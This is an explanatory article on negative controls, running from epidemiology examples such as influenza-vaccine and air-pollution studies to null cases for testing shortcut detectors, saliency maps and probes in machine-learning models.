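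| Period | Relative risk of death (95% interval) | Relative risk of hospitalisation for pneumonia (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Vaccinated people had a 61% lower risk of death than unvaccinated people before the season, when the vaccine had nothing to protect them from. The researchers concluded that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to explain the whole association between vaccination and lower risk of death during the season. The vaccine may still have prevented some deaths, but these data can't show that it did.

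The researchers also made the usual adjustment for illnesses recorded in the patients' medical files, which moved the estimates further from 1 in all three periods. The vaccinated were therefore probably sicker than the unvaccinated according to their records, and the diagnosis codes did not capture whatever made the vaccinated less likely to die. Without the pre-season comparison, someone could easily have mistaken the adjusted figures for an improvement.

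The control outcome here is the real outcome at a time when the exposure can't affect it. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, point out that this choice has an advantage because researchers know the same things determine whether the outcome gets noticed and recorded in both periods. They give the example of COVID-19 infections in the first two weeks after vaccination, before antibodies have formed.

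### A control exposure: air pollution on the following day

Tomorrow's air pollution can't cause today's asthma attacks, but it tends to resemble today's pollution, and the same weather influences both. *A Method for Detection of Residual Confounding* (Flanders, Klein and colleagues, 2011) works out when tomorrow's pollution can serve as a negative control, using data on ozone and emergency visits for asthma in Atlanta.

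Suppose still weather raises ozone for several days. If the weather also worsens asthma by another route, such as pollen, it confounds the association between ozone and asthma visits, and it links tomorrow's ozone to today's visits. If the weather affects asthma only through ozone, there is no confounding, but tomorrow's ozone still correlates with today's visits because it correlates with today's ozone. Flanders and colleagues therefore include both days' ozone in the same model. If tomorrow's ozone is still associated with today's visits after accounting for today's ozone, that suggests a problem such as confounding.

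To test how well this works, they simulated daily visits from a model fitted to the Atlanta data, then analysed the simulated visits with a factor deliberately left out. In the simulations below, ozone had no effect on asthma. The bias is in the log rate ratio per 25 parts per billion of ozone. The AUC is the probability that a flawed analysis produces a stronger signal in the control than a correct one does, so 0.5 is chance.

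| Factor left out | Bias | Control significant | AUC | AUC, also adjusting for next-day weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 | 5.2% | – | – |
| Day of the week | 0.0070 | 77.3% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Time trend | −0.0077 | 44.1% | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Time trend and month | −0.0439 | 100% | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Maximum temperature | 0.0112 | 13.6% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Minimum and maximum temperature | 0.0127 | 24.4% | 0.70 | 0.50 |

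In these rows, leaving out maximum temperature caused more bias than leaving out the day of the week, but the control detected the omission of temperature in 13.6% of simulations and that of the day of the week in 77.3%. This doesn't match Flanders and colleagues' statement that the control tended to be weakest where there was less confounding. The size of the hidden bias evidently isn't enough to predict whether a control will find it. The control also has to track the missing factor closely once the model has accounted for today's exposure.

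The last column shows the trade-off in adjusting for tomorrow's weather. Some other hidden factor might affect both tomorrow's weather and today's asthma, which would make the control fail even if nothing confounded the ozone estimate. The adjustment prevents that false alarm, but in these simulations it also removed nearly all of the control's ability to detect anything except the omission of day of the week.

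Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Short term exposure to air pollution and mortality in the US*, applied the same control to more than three million deaths in seven states. They compared pollution around the day of each death with pollution around the same weekday in other weeks of that month. An increase of 10 parts per billion in ozone was associated with 0.20% more deaths, and the same increase on the day after death was associated with 0.19% more. For fine particles, an increase of 10 micrograms per cubic metre was associated with 0.73% more deaths, but the next-day estimate was −0.36%. Pollution can't affect deaths that happened the day before, so the control failed for both pollutants. The negative next-day estimate suggests that the particle estimate is too low.

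### Subtracting the bias

Liu and colleagues treated the control's association as a measure of the bias and subtracted it, obtaining 0.00% for ozone and 1.09% for fine particles. The subtraction relies on assumptions, which a linear example shows.

Let $U$ be a hidden confounder with variance 1. The exposure is $A = U + e$, where $e$ is independent noise, also with variance 1, so $A$ has variance 2. The outcome is $Y = A + 2U$, which means that the true effect of $A$ on $Y$ is 1. The control outcome is $N = 2U$, which $A$ does not affect. The slope from regressing one variable on $A$ is its covariance with $A$ divided by the variance of $A$:

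$$\text{slope of } Y \text{ on } A = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A, Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(A)} = \frac{2 + 2}{2} = 2$$

$$\text{slope of } N \text{ on } A = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A, N)}{\operatorname{Var}(A)} = \frac{2}{2} = 1$$

The first slope is 2, twice the true effect of 1. The second slope is 1 but should be 0, which reveals the bias. Subtracting the second slope from the first gives 2 − 1 = 1, the true effect.

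Now let $N = 0.5U$. The control is still valid for detection, because $U$ causes it and $A$ does not. But its slope is 0.5/2 = 0.25, so subtraction gives 1.75, and the researcher would estimate the bias as 0.25 when it is 1. Because they don't observe $U$, they can't tell from the slopes for $Y$ and $N$ which case they are in.

The same reasoning applies to control exposures. Let $B = U + e'$ be tomorrow's pollution, where $e'$ is independent noise with variance 1. Regressing $Y$ on both $A$ and $B$ gives coefficients of about 1.67 and 0.67, and the difference is again 1. This works because $U$ contributes equally to $A$ and $B$. Liu and colleagues consider the equivalent assumption reasonable, but not certain, for two consecutive days.

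Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, call the assumption behind simple subtraction "bias equivalence" and consider it probably unrealistic. It fails badly in the influenza study. Because relative risks multiply, the correction there uses division instead of subtraction. Dividing the relative risk of death during the season (0.56) by the relative risk before it (0.39) gives 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine *increased* deaths by 44%. Dividing by the relative risk after the season (0.74) gives 0.76, a 24% reduction. The bias shrank over time, perhaps because the frailest unvaccinated people died early, so neither period's relative risk is an accurate measure of the bias during the season.

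Some methods don't need bias equivalence. In the control outcome calibration approach, which Penning de Vries and Groenwold review, the researcher regresses $N$ on both $A$ and $Y$, then takes minus the coefficient of $A$ divided by the coefficient of $Y$. When $N = 0.5U$, substituting $U = (Y - A)/2$ gives $N = 0.25Y - 0.25A$. The ratio is therefore 1, which is the true effect that subtraction failed to recover.

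It does so only because $Y - A$ reveals $U$ exactly. If $Y$ also contains independent noise with variance 1, the ratio falls to 0.5, so the corrected estimate is half the true effect, whereas the uncorrected estimate was twice the true effect. Penning de Vries and Groenwold find the same weakness and warn that even ordinary measurement error in the outcome biases the method.

Real corrections can differ just as much. Liu and colleagues also used a control outcome, deaths from non-alcoholic fatty liver disease, and found no association with any pollutant. A second correction, which used expected deaths from this disease as a stand-in for the hidden confounders, raised the ozone estimate from 0.20% to 0.30%. The same data therefore give an ozone effect of 0.00% or 0.30%, depending on which control is used.

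### Failed and clean controls

A failed control shows that something is wrong with the control analysis, but it doesn't identify the cause. Flanders and colleagues note that their control can't distinguish confounding from errors in measuring ozone or from a model that assumes the wrong shape of response. Selection can also make a control fail, for example if a study includes only people who went to hospital. Núñez and Matthews likewise say that control outcomes generally aren't specific to one type of bias, so a researcher who blames a particular bias needs reasons from outside the control.

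A negative control can fail even when the main analysis is sound. Suppose a hidden factor $W$ influences the exposure $A$ and the control outcome $N$ but has no direct effect on the real outcome $Y$. Let $A = W + e$, $Y = A$ and $N = 2W$, where $W$ and $e$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The slope of $Y$ on $A$ is 1, which is correct, but the slope of $N$ on $A$ is also 1, when it should be 0.

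Clean controls can mislead for the opposite reason, because two biases may cancel. Let the exposure be $A = U + V + e$, where $U$ and $V$ are hidden factors and all three terms are independent with variance 1. The control $N = 2U - 2V$ shares both hidden factors with the exposure, but its slope on $A$ is exactly 0. If the outcome is $Y = A + 2U$, its slope on $A$ is 5/3, or about 1.67, instead of the true effect of 1.

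Penning de Vries and Groenwold argue that negative controls may lack both sensitivity and specificity. Finding no bias in the control is reassuring only if an unbiased control implies an unbiased main analysis. Finding bias counts against the main analysis only if bias in the control implies bias there too. These assumptions are separate, and a control might satisfy one, both or neither.

A small sample can also hide an association in the negative control. Researchers can't prove that an association is exactly zero, and a small association in the control may correspond to a large bias elsewhere, as with $N = 0.5U$. The liver-disease control in the pollution study covers far fewer deaths than the main analysis, so the lack of a clear association could be partly due to an imprecise estimate.

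Many negative controls probably show no bias because they match the real variable poorly. Núñez and Matthews discuss a study of patients with kidney disease who either stopped or continued a drug that raises blood potassium. Patients who continued might get more blood tests, which would find more cases of high potassium even if the true rate was the same. The study used bone fractures as its control outcome, but fractures usually cause symptoms and bring people to hospital however often a clinic tests their blood. A better control would be another blood result that the drug doesn't affect, such as cholesterol, because extra testing would turn up more abnormal values there too.

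Whether a negative control can reveal a bias can also depend on the study design. Trang, Bazelier and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs*, describe a COVID-19 vaccine study that used hip fractures as a control outcome. The study compared periods before and after vaccination in the same people, so a change in hospital use during the pandemic could distort the results. Hip fractures could reveal this bias. If the study had compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people on the same dates, both groups would have been at the same stage of the pandemic, and hip fractures would not have been informative about this bias.

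### What the 2026 guidance asks for

Many published studies don't explain why their negative control should work. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Of these papers, 43.5% didn't specify the type of bias the controls were meant to address, and only 4.3% justified the assumption of a shared bias structure.

Their guidance is that researchers first write down the expected sources and direction of the bias, preferably with a causal graph, and decide whether to detect the bias or correct for it. They then list candidate controls that meet the first condition. For a drug study, this means looking for pairs with no reported link in product labels, case reports, trials, large observational studies or animal experiments. Published reference sets can shorten the search. The evidence must cover enough patients, doses and time for the absence of a link to be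 informative.

Next, researchers check each candidate against the second condition. A perfect match is rare, so Bots and colleagues ask them to decide beforehand whether the control must share every confounder or only the important ones, and whether the confounders' effects must match in size or only in direction. The control also has to be common enough in the data to give a usable estimate. The researchers then repeat the main analysis with the control in place of the real variable.

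Researchers should also define a null result before seeing any results. Suppose the control's slope is 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.60. Because the interval includes both 0 and 0.60, people could read it as either clean or biased, depending on what they hope to find. One option is to call the control clean only if the whole interval lies between −0.20 and 0.20, which would make this result inconclusive. They also need to justify those limits. If the control carries a quarter of the bias, as with $N = 0.5U$, a slope of 0.20 would correspond to a bias of 0.80 in the main analysis.

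If several negative controls show bias in different directions, averaging them can produce an overall estimate of no bias even though some of them failed. Bots and colleagues suggest ranking the controls beforehand by how likely they are to meet the assumptions. A separate approach uses dozens of controls to calibrate *P* values and confidence intervals, without checking the bias structure of each one. Bots and colleagues also warn that negative controls can be poor at finding biases that pull an estimate towards zero. A positive control, where the true effect is known and not zero, may work better for those.

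Even after these steps, nobody can verify that the control and the real variable share the same hidden sources of bias, so Bots and colleagues recommend weighing the result together with other evidence.

### Controls on a model and controls on a detector

Each control so far tests a single association. Controls can also test the procedure used to find associations, as Lumley and Sheppard (1999) showed in *Assessing Seasonal Confounding and Model Selection Bias in Air Pollution Epidemiology*. An earlier study had linked fine particles to hospital admissions for asthma in Seattle. Nobody knew how long pollution takes to affect asthma, so the procedure could try delays of zero to six days and keep the one with the largest estimated effect.

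Lumley and Sheppard ran this procedure on 400 simulated pollution records that followed Seattle's seasons and temperatures but had no effect on asthma. With the delay fixed at zero, the median estimate was close to zero (−0.0002, in log relative risk per microgram per cubic metre). When the procedure chose the best of seven delays, the median rose to 0.0013, about half the 0.0027 estimated from the real data. The simulated estimate exceeded the real one in 2 of the 400 runs when the delay was fixed and in 32 when the procedure chose it.

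They also ran the procedure with real pollution records from two and three years later, which can't have caused the earlier admissions, and got 0.0021 and 0.0018. The original study had its own control, which ran the same search on admissions for appendicitis. This tested the effect of trying several delays, but it couldn't reveal seasonal confounding in the asthma results because appendicitis doesn't follow the same seasonal pattern as asthma.

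In machine learning, negative controls also apply in two places. A control on the *model* tests whether it responds where it should not. For the network that detects arthritis, an evaluator could cover the knee joint in every radiograph and check whether the network still separates arthritic from healthy patients. If it does, it is using something outside the joint. Both original conditions apply, so the covered image must contain no legitimate sign of arthritis, such as swelling around the joint, and must still contain the shortcut. If the cover also hides the hospital tag, a network that relies on the tag will pass the test.

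A control on the *detector* tests whether it reports a shortcut where none exists. The evaluator could assign tags to radiographs at random, so that the tag predicts nothing, then train the same kind of network on them and run the detector on that network. If the evaluator confirms that changing the tag doesn't change the network's output, a report that the network relies on the tag is a false alarm. This test case should also resemble the real one in anything that could make the detector err, including the number of candidate shortcuts it searches. If a model fails its own control but the detector reports nothing, the detector has probably missed a shortcut, although the failed control doesn't identify which one.

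## Measuring a detector's false alarms

A detector's report is evidence of a shortcut only if the detector would probably not have reported one when none existed. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the general point as the ratio of the probability of a convincing result when the claim is true to its probability when the claim is false. Suppose a detector reports the hospital tag for 90% of networks that rely on it and 30% of networks that don't. The ratio is 3, so an engineer who gave even odds that the arthritis network relies on the tag should now put the probability at 75%. If a detector reports the tag for every network, the ratio is 1 and the report should not change anyone's estimate.

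Tests with planted shortcuts measure the numerator of this ratio. Measuring the denominator requires null cases, which contain no shortcut of the tested kind.

### Four kinds of null case

Evaluators can build null cases in four main ways. Each tests a different explanation for the detector's reports on other cases, and rules it out if the detector reports no shortcut.

| Null case | How to build it | What silence rules out |
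|---|---|---|
| No group difference | Draw synthetic data for tagged and untagged patients from the same distribution | Noise, a loose threshold or too many comparisons cause the reports |
| Random weights | Use the network before any training | The image or the network's design causes the reports, whatever the network learned |
| Shuffled labels | Train on radiographs with randomly reassigned diagnoses | Any trained network triggers a report, even if the labels have nothing to do with the images |
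| Balanced data | Train on the real diagnoses, with the tag equally common in both classes | The detector reports the tag merely because it is conspicuous |

Balanced data comes closest to real use, because the network has learned to recognise arthritis and the tags are there to be reported.

These recipes don't guarantee that the network ignores the tag. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but adding a tag will still change its output slightly. A network trained on shuffled labels can fit them only by memorising individual radiographs, and a tag may help it recognise some of them. Shuffling can also leave the tag correlated with the labels by chance. If 500 of 1,000 radiographs have a tag, about one shuffle in twenty leaves the tag over 6 percentage points more common in one class than in the other.

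Even if a tag is equally common in both classes overall, it may still be associated with arthritis among older patients and with healthy knees among younger ones. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) also warn in *ShortKit-ML* that oversampling, a common way to balance data by repeating examples from smaller groups, may not reduce disparities and can increase them. The evaluator should therefore change the tag and measure the effect on each network's output before calling that network a null case.

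A model trained on ordinary data may have natural shortcuts that nobody has thought of, so it is never certain to be a null case. Counting every unexpected report, such as "crowd noise" for the applause classifier, as a false alarm would penalise a detector for any such shortcut it found.

### Detectors that always raise an alarm

Cajas and colleagues measured false alarms for detectors that work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent images. Their software, ShortKit-ML, takes the embeddings, the diagnoses and a recorded attribute such as sex. It looks for associations between the embeddings and the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis.

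The researchers tested 12 of the software's more than 20 detectors on synthetic embeddings. They drew the embedding values from a standard normal distribution, then shifted a few dimensions so that two groups differed by δ standard deviations. When δ = 0, the groups don't differ, so any alarm is false. They ran each setting with 10 random seeds. The table gives the share of runs in which each detector raised an alarm. Embeddings have 128 dimensions unless stated otherwise.

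| Detector | No difference | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias direction, SIS, demographic parity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Geometric | 0.00 (1.00 with 256 or more dimensions) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frequency | 1.00 with 512 dimensions | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical test | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Clustering | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Equalized odds, GroupDRO, GCE, SSA | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
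| Vote: at least 7 of the 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The three detectors in the first row raised an alarm on all the null data at every embedding size. Bias direction looks for a direction in the embedding that separates the groups, SIS looks for a small set of inputs sufficient for a prediction, and demographic parity compares how often each group gets a positive prediction. All three would have had perfect sensitivity on a test that used only planted shortcuts.

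The geometric detector's false alarms may come from chance differences that add up over many dimensions. With 500 people per group and no true difference, the distance between the two group averages is still about 0.7 standard deviations in 128 dimensions and 1.4 in 512. A fixed threshold that works for short embeddings can therefore give false alarms for long ones.

Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms in these runs, but by a smaller margin than the number seven suggests. On synthetic data, three detectors always raised an alarm and four never did, so with 128 dimensions, reaching seven required agreement from four of the other five. With 512 dimensions, the geometric and frequency detectors also always raised an alarm, which left null data only two alarms short of the threshold. The vote also missed the weak shortcut with δ = 0.2, which only five detectors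 reported, including the three that always raise an alarm.

Cajas and colleagues then ran 13 detectors on embeddings of 2,000 CheXpert chest X-rays from seven different networks. Depending on the network, 6 to 8 of the 13 detectors reported sex as a shortcut. When the researchers dropped the three detectors that always raise an alarm, the count fell to 3–5 of 10. Also dropping the geometric and frequency detectors, which fail on long embeddings, would leave 2–4 of 8. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, only the bias direction detector reported sex, so the adjusted count is 0 of 10.

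The reports about sex may still be correct. Sex affects the anatomy visible in a chest X-ray, and the linear probe, which had no false alarms in the table, recovered it from six of the seven networks. But Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the networks relied on sex.

The false-alarm rates on synthetic data also don't reliably predict those on real embeddings. The geometric detector always raised an alarm on null data with 256 or more dimensions but never on the CheXpert embeddings, even though at least one of the networks produces 768 dimensions. A more realistic null case would keep the real embeddings and randomly reassign the recorded sex among patients with the same diagnosis. This would preserve the size and structure of the embeddings while removing the association that the software is designed to detect.

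ShortKit-ML tests only attributes that the user names and has labels for, so its results can help assess a detector's false alarms but not its ability to discover a shortcut nobody suspected.

### Randomised models and control tasks

Researchers used randomised models to check explanation methods well before they applied null cases to shortcut detectors. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heat maps from a trained image network with maps from the same network after randomising its weights, either layer by layer or all at once. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels to over 95% accuracy on the training images, but these networks did no better than chance on new images.

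Maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed substantially, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which highlights outlines without using any model. The result for integrated gradients was mixed, because its maps still looked like the original object but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched.

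Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images may have caused some of these failures. In a picture containing only a handwritten digit, a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may do the same because there is nothing else to highlight. They built tasks where the right answer depended on one of two objects, such as a cup of espresso beside a baboon. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

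A false alarm on a random network may therefore be due more to the test images than to the detector. For the arthritis network, the evaluator should include radiographs with several features that a detector could report, so that a map highlighting the tag can be distinguished from one highlighting whatever stands out.

Language researchers developed a similar check for probes, which are small models trained to predict some property from a network's internal activity. A probe might predict parts of speech accurately because the network represents them, or because the probe memorised which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, created a control task by giving each distinct word a random part of speech, then trained the same kind of probe on these labels. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the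 control task. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored almost the same on the real task, 97.2%, but only 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points.

Critics questioned whether random labels make a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is to memorise words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its new probe ranked as the least selective under the control task but the most selective in a comparison with randomised models. An evaluator who reports only one type of null case can therefore reach a conclusion that another type would reverse.

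### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. The analysis identified "brain activity" related to the emotions in the photographs because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the inner workings of neural networks has a similar problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes comparing each finding with the results of the same analysis on null models.

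The test needs a score $T$ from the real model and scores from $B$ null models. Its *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models scoring at least } T}{B + 1}$$

If 4 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the real one, *p* is 5/101, or about 0.05. With *B* random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100.

One experiment used probes on the internal activity of the language model BERT to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, because even random layers pass on information about which words are in the review. In a second experiment, the probes predicted parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random copies.

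Some shortcut detectors rely on probes. If a probe recovers patients' sex as well from an untrained network as from the trained one, its success shows that the X-rays reveal sex, but not that training made the network represent it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such a test a low bar. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and all fit it better than they fit a random network. The test also depends on which null models the researcher chooses. Comparing with random weights shows whether training mattered, while comparing with a partly trained network shows whether the finding needed full training.

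### Calibrating scores against null cases

Many detectors compute a score, such as a *z*-score, and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold from statistical theory. That threshold is right only if scores on null cases follow the distribution the theory assumes. Epidemiologists have a method that replaces this assumption with measurements. *Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) applied it to drug-safety research and estimated that at least 54% of published findings with *p* < 0.05 would not be significant after this calibration.

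The method, called empirical calibration, uses many negative controls. Schuemie, in *Method Validity*, assumes that the estimate from each one contains a bias and some sampling error. The biases follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which the researcher estimates from the controls. If a new estimate is $z$ and its sampling error has standard deviation $\tau$, the calibrated two-sided *p*-value is

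$$p = 2\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{|z - \mu|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Suppose a detector gives the hospital tag a *z*-score of 2.5. In theory, null scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so *p* = 0.012. But when the evaluator runs the detector on many null networks, the scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The tag's score is therefore (2.5 − 1.0)/1.2 = 1.25 standard deviations above the null mean, and *p* is about 0.21. The uncalibrated test would flag about 22% of null cases instead of the intended 5%. To restore the 5% rate, the evaluator would have to raise the upper threshold from 1.96 to 3.35, which would reduce sensitivity somewhat.

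Estimating the spread reliably requires many null cases. With 20, a measured spread of 1.2 has a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 1.75, so even if the mean is exactly 1.0, *p* could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.39. Schuemie recommends 50 to 100 negative controls as a rule of thumb. Bots and colleagues report that the original study used 37 in one example and 67 in the other.

Calibration also assumes that the biases are normally distributed, which *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) identifies as critical. That assumption could easily fail for detectors. The geometric detector in ShortKit-ML never raised an alarm on null embeddings with 128 dimensions and always did with 256, so a single normal curve fitted to both sizes would probably describe neither. Ranking the real score among the null scores, as in the dead-salmon test, doesn't require a normal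 distribution, but it would take at least 83 null cases to reach a *p*-value of 0.012.

The null cases may not have the same biases as the case under test. Schuemie considers the true bias structure unknowable and relies on a large, varied set of controls to represent it. Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, tested calibration in simulations. Calibrated confidence intervals contained the true effect more often under most kinds of bias, especially when the controls shared the hidden confounder. The improvement was small when they didn't. For detectors, this suggests that 100 unrealistic null networks may be less useful than a smaller number that resemble the real one.

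### How many null cases are enough

Suppose a detector raises no alarms in *n* independent null cases. If its true false-alarm rate is *f*, the probability of this result is $(1-f)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of *f* that makes this probability 5%:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector raises no alarms in n null cases, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. With no alarms in 30 null cases, the rate could still be 10%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes about 60 cases without an alarm, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300.

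For small *n* the exact formula gives a slightly lower limit. The seven-detector vote in ShortKit-ML raised no false alarms at any embedding size, but 10 seeds at one size can only show that the rate is below about 26%. By the same arithmetic, the detectors that raised an alarm in all 10 runs have a false-alarm rate of at least 74%, so 10 seeds are enough to reject a very bad detector, though too few to approve a good one.

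The *n* in this rule counts independent null cases. If an evaluator trains one network on balanced data and tests it with 10,000 radiographs, *n* is still 1, because a quirk of that network could affect every result.

### Null cases that are too easy

A detector may raise no false alarms on a set of null cases only because those cases would never have fooled it. The last digit of a person's social security number, Schuemie's example, would be a useless negative control for this reason, and so would being struck by lightning in the vaccine study.

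Shuffling often produces a baseline that is too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical concepts inside networks that solve physics equations. When it shuffled a concept's values across positions in space and time, every real concept easily beat the shuffled version, because real concepts vary smoothly and shuffled ones don't. *PhysSAE* instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as the baseline, and required a concept to score above the 95th percentile of their scores.

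Shuffling labels within groups is a harder test than shuffling them all together. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states, copied from a language model's step-by-step reasoning, will recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The paper therefore compares the probes with a control in which labels are shuffled only among states at the same position, which preserves that cue. The probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 in area under the ROC curve for one model and 0.263 for another.

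Null cases can also differ from real ones in a way that distorts the comparison. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studies circuits, the sets of connections that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour, and measures how often two reasonable analyses lead to different claims. At a fixed circuit size, claims changed in 27% of pairs for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones, so the discovered circuits were more stable. Overall, the figures were 73% and 68%, which made the discovered circuits seem less stable. Random circuits with over 1,000 connections lowered the second figure because they touched every component and could produce only one claim.

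The null case should include the whole search too. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) runs complete trading workflows on synthetic markets that have realistic features, such as bursts of volatility, but no predictable returns. A shortcut detector that tests 100 independent candidate features on a null case has a 71% chance of finding at least one *z*-score beyond ±2.5. Testing only the hospital tag on null networks would hide this risk. The heat maps that partly highlighted the tag in normal models suggest that null cases should also contain conspicuous tags that the network doesn't rely on.

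A detector that passes such tests may still make many wrong reports. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined a common way of labelling features inside language models, which assigns each feature to the word most over-represented when it is active. The method rejected all 16 null features, a set the paper describes as limited. The researchers then removed real features that the method had accepted, to see whether this hurt the model's predictions of the assigned word more than its other predictions. It did for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The removal test may miss some real effects, so 45% isn't a direct estimate of precision, but rejecting all 16 null features didn't establish that the accepted labels were right.

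## Choosing negative controls for a trained model

Null cases show how often a detector raises false alarms, but nothing about the shortcuts of a particular deployed model. A negative control on the model itself can reveal that something is wrong before anyone has guessed which shortcut is responsible. To design one, an evaluator has to translate the epidemiological terms into those of a classifier:

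| Epidemiology | Example | Classifier | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden common cause | Frailty | Hidden acquisition process | Which hospital and machine produced the radiograph |
| Exposure | Vaccination | Input | Knee radiograph |
| Outcome | Death during the influenza season | Label | Arthritis |
| Negative-control exposure | Tomorrow's air pollution, in place of today's | Control input | Radiograph with the joint covered |
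| Negative-control outcome | Death before the season | Control label | Whether the appointment was before noon |

The translation to classifiers is loose, because a radiograph doesn't cause arthritis in the way a vaccine may prevent death. The condition of no causal link therefore becomes a condition about the information in the image. A covered radiograph must contain no legitimate sign of arthritis, and the anatomy in a full radiograph must not reveal the appointment time. The condition of shared bias structure is unchanged, so appointment times must differ between hospitals.

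There are two ways to use either kind of control:

| | Retrain on the control | Query the deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Control input | Train a new network to detect arthritis in covered radiographs | Give covered radiographs to the deployed network |
| Control label | Train a new network to predict the appointment time | Check whether the deployed network's arthritis scores predict the appointment time |

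Retraining shows whether a shortcut is available in the data, but not whether the deployed network relies on it, because that network may have learned something else. Querying the deployed network provides evidence about whether it does, although the results are often harder to interpret.

### Covering the relevant part of an image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained detectors on X-rays from several public collections, but all the COVID-19 images came from one of them. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, blacked out a large square in the centre of each X-ray, hiding most of the lungs, and trained a network to recognise which of four collections the image came from. The AUC for telling any two collections apart was between 0.92 and 0.999.

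These figures are for recognising the source, not the disease. But if every COVID-19 image comes from one collection, recognising the source is enough to get the diagnosis right. Maguolo and Nanni also trained networks to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, with the lungs still covered, and took the non-COVID test images from a collection the networks had never seen. The AUC was only 0.36 to 0.68.

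Covering the relevant region is difficult because the cover itself can carry information. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) dealt with this in stages when they tested melanoma classifiers. They first blacked out the lesion, which left its silhouette. Irregular borders are a sign of melanoma, so they next covered the silhouette with a rectangle. A tight rectangle still shows the lesion's size, and melanomas are usually larger than benign lesions, so they finally enlarged every rectangle to at least 250 × 250 pixels in a 299 × 299 image.

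New networks trained on each version of the images performed worse once the lesion and its border were gone, but even with the largest rectangles their AUC stayed above 0.67, the AUC dermatologists had achieved on a separate set of 100 complete images. Networks trained on entirely black images had an AUC of 0.50, as expected by chance.

Even the largest rectangles may have leaked some information about the lesions. Lesions too big for a 250 × 250 rectangle were given a larger one, so the biggest lesions were still recognisable as big. Each rectangle was also centred on its lesion, which revealed the lesion's position. The surrounding skin may also show a patient's age or the part of the body, both of which affect the risk of melanoma. Bissoto and colleagues think the visible skin was unlikely to hold useful medical information, and they are probably right that image artefacts explain much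 of the result, but the experiment can't separate the effect of artefacts from the effects of these other cues.

### Retraining and querying on the same images

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues used both procedures in *Mask of Truth* (2025). They made five versions of each of 93,203 chest X-rays. One was the full image, two had the lungs removed and two showed only the lungs. In each pair, one mask followed the outline of the lungs and the other was a rectangle. They trained separate networks on each version to recognise five conditions.

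Networks trained and tested on the same version of the X-rays had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93 for effusion (fluid around the lungs). Networks given images without the rectangle containing the lungs still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. Predictions from the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.77, and the image networks had higher AUCs for each condition. The area outside the lungs therefore holds more predictive information than those three facts.

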